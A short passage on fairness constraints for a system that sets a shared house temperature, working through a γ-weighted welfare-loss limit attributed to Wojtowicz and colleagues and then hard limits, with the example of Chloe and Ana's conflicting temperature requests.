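Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a softer limit that allows a person to lose welfare if the group gains enough. They measure each person's willingness to accept such a loss by a number, γ, from 0 to 1, and require (1 − γ) times the person's loss to be no more than γ times the gain in average welfare. Compared with the coin toss, a warm house lowers Chloe's welfare by 0.5 and raises average welfare by about 0.17, so the limit allows it only if her γ is at least 0.75. Someone has to decide what Chloe's γ should be, and she may disagree with the decision.

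A builder could avoid utilities by limiting what the system may do, for example by setting a maximum temperature. Such limits are easy to check and are not easily outweighed by the sum of small gains to other people. But people can disagree about limits too. If Chloe asks for a maximum of 18 degrees and Ana for a minimum of 20, no setting satisfies both, and somebody has to decide which limit to relax.
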